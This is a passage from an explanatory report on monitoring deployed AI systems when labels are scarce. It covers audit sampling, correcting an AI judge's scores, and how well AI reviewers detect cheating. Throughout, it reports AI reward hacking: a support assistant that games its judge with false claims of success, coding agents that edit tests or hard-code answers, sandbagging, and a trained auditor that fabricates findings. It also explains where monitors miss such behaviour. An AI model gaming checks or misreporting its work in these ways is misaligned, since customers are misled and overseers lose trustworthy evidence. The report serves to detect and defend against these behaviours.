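Every method that works without labels relies on assumptions about what has changed. Unlabelled data show which inputs a system receives but not the right answers, and accuracy depends on both. If the right answers can change freely, the same unlabelled data are compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data can be determined only if the assumptions and the available data leave just one possible relation between inputs and right answers. They also show that a method that is correct when only the mix of inputs has changed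 will be wrong when only the mix of right answers has changed, and vice versa.

For example, of the 800 tickets the retailer's judge originally passed, 95% were solved, and of the 200 it failed, 20% were. If its pass rate falls to 65%, as it did when the courier lost parcels, but nobody at the retailer knows why, the retailer can make either of two assumptions.

| What the retailer assumes has stayed the same | Calculation | Estimated share solved |
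|---|---|---|
| The judge's pass rates on solved and unsolved tickets | (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 | 60% |
| The share of solved tickets among those the judge passes and among those it fails | 0.65 × 0.95 + 0.35 × 0.20 | 69% |

Both estimates use the same old labels and the same new pass rate, and we can't tell which is more accurate from the judge's verdicts without new labels, however many verdicts we collect. If neither assumption holds, the true share could be below 60% or above 69%.

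With a suitable assumption, the estimates can still be useful. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. If the model was right on 80% of labelled examples, the operator finds the level of confidence that 80% of those examples exceeded. If only 71% of new examples exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 71%. On several image and text datasets, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But their proof implies that the method must fail on some shifts. For example, after the retailer shortens its returns window, an assistant that hasn't received the new rule will approve late returns as confidently as before, and the estimate won't fall.

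*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) instead assumes that the shift affects only the labels and a few input features. That assumption might hold for a sudden rise in one type of refund claim, but it would not hold for a new policy. To choose a method, the operator therefore needs to know something about the cause of the change, and has to learn it from a source other than the unlabelled data.

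Solozobov demonstrates this limit on 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days of payments, then monitored its scores, inputs and confidence over the next five 30-day periods. Adding noise to three input features changed the combined monitoring signal in all five periods. Relabelling fraudulent payments as legitimate, without changing the inputs, did not change the signal in any period, even though the labelled fraud rate fell as low as 0.2%.

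The second result follows from the design, since the monitors never saw the labels and received the same data as before. The 100% detection rate in the first result is less impressive than it sounds, because Solozobov counted a change as detected if the signal differed from its value for the same period without the added noise. Someone operating a live system has no undisturbed copy of the same month's data to compare with.

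### Which signals move in each failure

The retailer's four failures would affect the signals differently.

| | Inputs | Outputs | Confidence | Disagreement between judges | User behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming: the assistant announces success in every reply | No change | Change when the tuned prompt goes live | May rise | No change if both judges fall for the phrase | May not change for days |
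| Version drift: a stricter judge | No change | Same replies, lower pass rate | The judge's may change | Changes if the other judge stays the same | No change |
| Distribution shift: questions about phone contracts | Change | Change | May fall | May rise | More retries and requests for staff |
| Decay: reference answers with the old returns policy | No change | No change | No change | No change if both judges use the old answers | Little or no change |

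The shift is the easiest to detect because the tickets are different. But the PSI can't be calculated for a category with no earlier traffic, so the retailer can count new topics in an "other" category that already has some.

A change of judge moves the pass rate but not customers' behaviour, so if the retailer sees this pattern, it has good reason to suspect the judge. It can confirm this by re-scoring its stored replies. An update to the assistant would usually change the replies too, and perhaps customers' behaviour.

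Gaming can do serious damage before any signal changes. The new phrase appears in the outputs when the tuned prompt goes live, but the developers expect replies to change after an update. If they use the new replies as the baseline, later comparisons will show nothing unusual. Customers who believe a refund is on its way don't retry or ask for a person. When the money doesn't arrive, some may phone the shop or dispute the payment with their bank, but the assistant's logs won't record either.

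The outdated returns policy is even harder to detect, because the 80 customers per 1,000 whose returns the assistant wrongly approves got what they wanted and have no reason to complain. If the retailer had instead lengthened its returns window, the assistant would refuse valid returns, and at least some of those customers would object. User behaviour is therefore much better at revealing mistakes that harm customers than mistakes that harm the shop.

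### What operators monitor in practice

NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, lists detecting drift and the lack of reliable correct answers among the main barriers to checking whether a system still works. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten US federal agencies. Participants asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review, and one said it was unclear what to do once a monitor finds an anomaly. The report does not recommend particular tests or thresholds.

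*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 academic publications and 57 other sources, mostly websites for monitoring tools. The most common monitoring targets were operational measures such as speed and cost, changes in inputs and outputs, and safety. Concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, was a target in only two of the 94 sources. Fifteen sources reported late or missing labels as a problem, and eight offered ways to handle it, such as substitute measures whose reliability remains an open question.

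The count of two probably makes concept drift look more neglected than it is. A team that regularly compares predictions with real outcomes will notice the errors drift causes even if it never uses the term, and the review puts such comparisons in a separate category. The review also counts publications, so it can't show what share of companies use each method. Still, it supports the conclusion that operators monitor what is easy to see far more often than they check whether the answers are right.

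There is also little evidence that the available tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live use. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites. Some vendors report thousands of customers, but Naveed and colleagues note that wide use doesn't show that a tool finds problems accurately. The retailer can test a tool by replaying a month of old tickets with known faults added, such as wrong refund amounts or a missing policy, and counting how many of those faults it finds.

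Solozobov's framework measures how far an operator can still trust its old evidence. It combines four quantities into a score: the share of decisions with confirmed outcomes, the age of the latest labels, the model's estimated reliability, and how closely current inputs resemble the old ones. In a simulation without drift, the score fell from 0.51 after 30 days without new labels to 0.42 after 60. Solozobov chose the weights and the rate of ageing for fraud detection, so the retailer shouldn't copy them. But the score falls as labels age, whereas a chart of inputs can stay flat for a year and suggest that nothing needs checking.

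Some failures leave every unlabelled signal unchanged, so Solozobov recommends checking real outcomes at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the operator can tolerate. If the retailer can tolerate at most a month of wrongly approved returns, it needs fresh labels at least once a month, even when no alarm has sounded.

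## How should samples be audited by people and by AI reviewers?

Labels take staff time, so the retailer has to choose which tickets to check. Staff will never find a false pass if they check only the tickets that the judge has failed, though this may seem efficient because most of those tickets contain a real problem.

In the gaming case, where the assistant learned to announce success in every reply, such a review would even be reassuring.

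| Per 1,000 tickets | Before gaming | After gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Judge fails | 200 | 150 |
| Unsolved among these | 160 (80%) | 120 (80%) |
| Judge passes | 800 | 850 |
| Unsolved among these | 40 (5%) | 280 (33%) |

Staff would find a real problem in 80% of the failed tickets both before and after the gaming, so the judge would seem just as accurate. They would also have fewer tickets to read. But a random sample of 400 tickets from all traffic would contain about 112 false passes.

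Staff can still check extra failed tickets to collect examples, as long as they weight the results by each group's share of all tickets. Suppose they check 200 passed and 200 failed tickets after the gaming and find that 33% of the passed tickets and 80% of the failed ones are unsolved. If 85% of all tickets passed, the overall unsolved share is 0.85 × 0.33 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 40%, while a plain average over the 400 tickets would give about 56%.

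Research datasets have the same weakness. METR (2025) published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts labelled for cheating and similar behaviour. Nobody thoroughly checked 8,229 of them that seemed harmless, and METR expects about 6% of those, or almost 500, to be mislabelled. The whole collection has 103 confirmed examples of unprompted reward hacking.

Planting failures is a quicker way to look for misses. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for agents that reach the right answer without doing the work. For two of the models, the researchers checked all 63 flagged runs by hand, and every flag was correct. They then inserted the right answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs where nothing supported the answer, and 2 of the 45 where the agent's code had written the answer. The retailer could change the refund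 amount in some good replies and count how many the judge catches. But planted failures test only for faults somebody has thought of, so the retailer still needs the random sample.

Auditing only some of the answers that pass an automatic check can achieve most of the benefit of auditing them all. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small language model learned to replace digits in a sequence, but the automatic check looked at only the last two. Ordinary training raised the reward but lowered correctness. When the researchers used audits to correct the training, 97.2% of answers were right if they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% if they audited a quarter of them. However, this task is easy to audit because the right answer is always clear.

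### What a clean sample can show

Suppose staff check *n* random tickets and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tickets are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the *rule of three*, if a random sample of n tickets contains no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The retailer can therefore use 300 clean tickets to show that the rate is under 1%, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per ticket. One failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is under 0.1% would take 3,000 clean tickets and 250 hours, so random audits are a poor way to rule out rare disasters.

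If staff notice only 80% of failures, the bound for 300 clean tickets rises to 3 / (0.8 × 300) = 1.25%.

A sample can also miss failures that occur in clusters. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agent work, reports an audit of 4,352 runs that found four confirmed cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task. The overall rate of about 0.09% is a poor guide to the rate on any particular task, and an auditor who sampled only the other tasks would have found no cases. Similarly, if the retailer takes all 300 tickets from one quiet week, the result applies only to weeks like that one.

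### Two ways to correct the judge's score

When a sample contains failures, the retailer can use it to correct the judge's score for all traffic. Suppose the judge scored 10,000 recent tickets from the gaming case and passed 85% of them, but the assistant solved only 60%.

One correction, which the retailer also used after the courier lost parcels, uses the judge's error rates to estimate the share of tickets actually solved. It subtracts the false-pass rate from the score, then divides the result by the difference between the judge's pass rates on solved and unsolved tickets. The estimate is right only if those rates haven't changed since they were measured.

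With the error rates that the retailer measured before launch, the result is

(0.85 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 87%.

This is even further from the truth than the uncorrected score, because gaming has raised the false-pass rate from 20% to 70%. With the new rate, the formula gives (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 60%, which is right. The retailer can learn the new rate only by labelling new tickets.

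The other correction, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't need separate error rates. Staff label a fresh random sample, scoring each solved ticket 1 and each unsolved ticket 0, and subtract the judge's verdict on the same ticket. The retailer then adds the average difference to the judge's score for all traffic. In a typical sample, staff find 60% of tickets solved and the judge passes 85%, so the average difference is −0.25 and the corrected score is

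0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

To calculate the standard error, assume that the sample consists of 400 random tickets besides the 10,000. The difference is −1 for the 28% of tickets that are false passes, +1 for the 3% that are false fails, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.28 + 0.03 − 0.25² = 0.2475. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The standard error is therefore

√(0.1275 / 10,000 + 0.2475 / 400) ≈ 0.025,

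or 2.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 65%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 400 labels, so judging another 10,000 tickets would barely help.

The retailer would get a slightly more precise estimate here by ignoring the judge. The 400 labels alone give a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 400), or 2.4 points. Before the gaming, when the judge made fewer mistakes, the same method would have reduced the standard error from 2.0 to 1.5 points, the same reduction as adding 340 labels. Prediction-powered inference thus removes even a bad judge's bias, but it improves precision only if the judge is accurate.

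Working backwards from error rates is much less precise here. If the retailer estimates the new error rates from the same 400 labels, the standard error is about 7 points, because the formula divides by a gap of only 0.25.

### How well AI reviewers find cheating

Staff can read 400 support tickets in 33 hours, but agents that work for hours leave far longer records. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them. METR warned that its AI analysts were often unreliable, and that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically sided with the agent it was reviewing.

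Several studies have measured how reliable such reviewers are. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems, along with most of the tests and the script that ran them. An agent could cheat by copying the expected answers or editing the tests. The study compared three ways to detect this cheating.

| Method | How it works | Errors |
|---|---|---|
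| Held-out tests | Run extra tests that the agent never saw | Of 14 solutions that passed only the visible tests, four were honest but too slow or missed an unusual case; three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test |
| Edit detection | Flag any change to the test files | Most flags came from Gemini, which deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed |
| Judge | A language model reads the problem and the final code | On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating |

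Held-out tests also miss failed attempts to cheat. Claude Code sometimes hard-coded a few answers and still failed the visible tests, so a researcher who looked only at passing solutions would not have counted those attempts.

The judge's results are good but are based on only 12 cases of cheating. Across all problems, including those with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two of the 12, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 2% to 48%. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the solutions that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so cheating that escaped all three methods would not count as a miss. They also expect detection to be harder in large software projects than in short programming puzzles.

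*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on more varied material. It combined 11 public datasets and had six inexpensive models classify 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. The AUC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, where guessing would give 0.5. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples and GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%.

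The averages obscure the models' weaker performance on long records of tool use, which matters for deployed agents. On MALT and TRACE, the two datasets with such records, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other four datasets, and the share of cheating they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in tasks and labels, so length may not be the cause.

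Removing the agents' written reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUC of a small Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849 but lowered that of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950. Training the small model as a detector helped on five of six datasets it had not seen but lowered its AUC by 0.14 on the sixth. Operators should therefore test an AI reviewer on their own transcripts, in the exact format the reviewer will receive.

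Larger models are better at catching misbehaviour in MALT, a collection of agent runs that METR released in October 2025. At the time of release, the best reviewers caught 80–90% of misbehaviour while wrongly flagging 5% of harmless runs. Hall and Thompson repeated the test a year later with GPT-5 and newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts the figure for reward hacking at about 98%.

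Both figures may be too optimistic for real use. METR found its examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification, so MALT probably contains too few subtle cases. The sandbagging examples mostly come from models that researchers had told to underperform. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original prompt.

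### When bad runs are rare

Even a reviewer that catches 98% of bad runs and wrongly flags only 5% of good ones produces mostly false alarms if bad runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, the reviewer catches 98 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 98 of its 593 flags, or 17%, are right.

| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
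|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 of 10 | 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 98 of 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 10% | 980 of 1,000 | 450 | 69% |

The number of false alarms barely depends on how much cheating there is. Staff would need 49 hours to check the 593 flags at five minutes each, or almost 300 hours if each flag required half an hour with a long transcript. OpenTools gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, which would fit the same error rates if about 3% of runs were bad.

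A stricter threshold reduces the work but misses more. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and the share caught to 60%, staff would get 60 real cases and about 50 false alarms, but 40 bad runs would go unnoticed. Alternatively, a second reviewer could check each flag. If it erred as often as the first but independently, requiring both to agree would leave 96 real cases and about 25 false alarms. In practice, reviewers share many errors, as Zhou's panel of three judges did.

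Hall and Thompson conclude that AI reviewers are not yet suitable where an operator must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. That second use is harder than it sounds when misbehaviour is rare. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.93% of runs, and the first correction gives

(0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 1%.

If the false-alarm rate were actually 4%, the same number of flags would mean that 2% of runs were bad. To measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point, the operator would have to test the reviewer on about 7,300 runs known to be clean.

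Checking the flags by hand avoids that problem. If staff read all 593 flagged runs, they find the 98 bad ones. If they also read 300 random runs from the 9,407 that the reviewer cleared and find nothing wrong, the rule of three allows for up to about 94 more. The operator can then report between 98 and about 190 bad runs, with most of the remaining uncertainty in the runs that the reviewer cleared.

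### Telling cheating from honest failure

Many false alarms come from agents that tried and failed, since an honest mistake can leave the same gap between score and result as a trick. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a test built to separate mistakes from tricks. An agent matches customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list it has marked complete. It can raise the score by removing difficult orders from the list or marking an order complete without doing the work. Kezendirane replayed every run and undid each trick to see whether the score fell.

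The main test used 60 runs by a small Llama model, of which 14 included an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures. With one prompt, a Llama model of the same size caught 13 of the 14 attempts but also flagged 20 of the 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it caught only four attempts but flagged no honest failures. The more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught nine attempts and flagged one honest failure. A program with two rules caught all 14, also with one false alarm.

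The rules covered only the two known tricks. Kezendirane then scripted a third, in which the agent adds extra orders to its list and completes them to raise the completed share. Gemini never flagged this trick, in 5 runs and then in 25 more, although its explanations usually described it correctly. Given the full record, the small Llama model flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. Staff should read a reviewer's reasons as well as its verdicts. The retailer can use rules for known tricks and rely partly on people reading random tickets to find new ones.

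A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what it can see. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model that saw only the task, the transcript and the outcome missed 65% of hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of clean runs, though the test covered only 40 runs. The transcript records what the agent tried, but a reviewer also needs the scoring program and its records to establish whether the attempt affected the score. Extra evidence can also make a reviewer less accurate. When Kezendirane added a list of relevant changes to the full record, the small model's false alarms on honest failures rose from 10 to 20, and Gemini caught 6 attempts instead of 10 with the same prompt.

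Developers can train better reviewers, but a reviewer can game its own training, just as a model can game a monitor used as its training target. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they rewarded individual investigations, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model. The researchers also had to include models without hidden behaviours, or the auditor would have wrongly flagged too many of them.

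### When human labellers disagree

Both corrections treat the staff's labels as correct. If staff mistake a fifth of the unsolved tickets in the gaming case for solved ones, they will count 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 68% as solved. Prediction-powered inference will then give 68% on average, however many tickets staff label.

Such mistakes are likely in long reviews. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) notes that a harmful statement may be one sentence in an otherwise reasonable reply, and so be easy to miss among many replies. It also cites earlier research in which auditors left out valid findings because writing reports was tedious. The retailer can give staff a short form instead of a report, and plant a few failures in their queue to measure how many they miss. It should also hide the judge's verdict from staff until they have given their own.

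Having two people label the same tickets independently reveals another kind of error. Their raw agreement can mislead, because two people who each pass 95% of tickets at random will agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. Suppose two staff members label 100 tickets from the gaming case. They agree that 54 are solved and 34 are not, and disagree on 12. The solved share is between 54% and 66%, depending on how many of the 12 were solved, and labelling more tickets would not narrow that range.

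Reviewers sometimes disagree about the rules rather than the evidence. A few of the EvilGenie problems had tests that rejected valid answers, and Gabor and colleagues accept that an agent that "fixed" such a test might be doing something useful. Most of GPT-5's supposed errors as a judge concerned these problems. If the retailer's staff disagree about whether a late refund counts as solved, the person responsible for the policy should decide, and staff should then relabel the affected tickets.

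Tickets that nobody can settle should stay in the total. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* keeps runs without a verdict in its total, which puts Gemini's cheating rate between 25.8% if all of those runs were clean and 54.6% if none were. Leaving them out would have given a single figure of 36.2% and hidden this uncertainty. Asking the agent doesn't resolve such cases, since AISI found that models did not consistently admit to cheating.

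### When experts are uneasy but the metrics look good

Experienced reviewers sometimes disagree with the metrics, as when OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. Such unease is weak evidence about how often something goes wrong, because testers see few conversations and may simply dislike change. But it can be the only evidence of a fault that no metric covers, and more good results from the same metrics would not rule that fault out.

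The retailer should delay the launch for a few days to investigate the testers' unease. The testers pick out the replies that bother them and try to say what is wrong, such as the assistant sounding too sure of itself. Other staff then compare whole conversations from the old and new assistants on 100 random tickets, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they would rather send for each ticket. If they prefer the old assistant on 65 tickets, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a split that uneven only about once in 280 trials. If their choices split evenly, a large overall drop in quality is unlikely, but the new assistant could still have a rare fault.

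Staff might prefer the old assistant for its warmer tone even if it solves fewer problems, so their preference doesn't settle what to do. The retailer should decide before the comparison what result would stop the launch, so that it doesn't use the good metrics to explain away a bad result. If the testers have identified a real fault, the retailer can add it to the judge's criteria and check the new criterion against human labels.

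The people who make this decision should also read some complete conversations. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR warned that its AI analysts' biases had probably influenced its impressions. The judge's biases may likewise leave a manager who reads only its summaries unconcerned.
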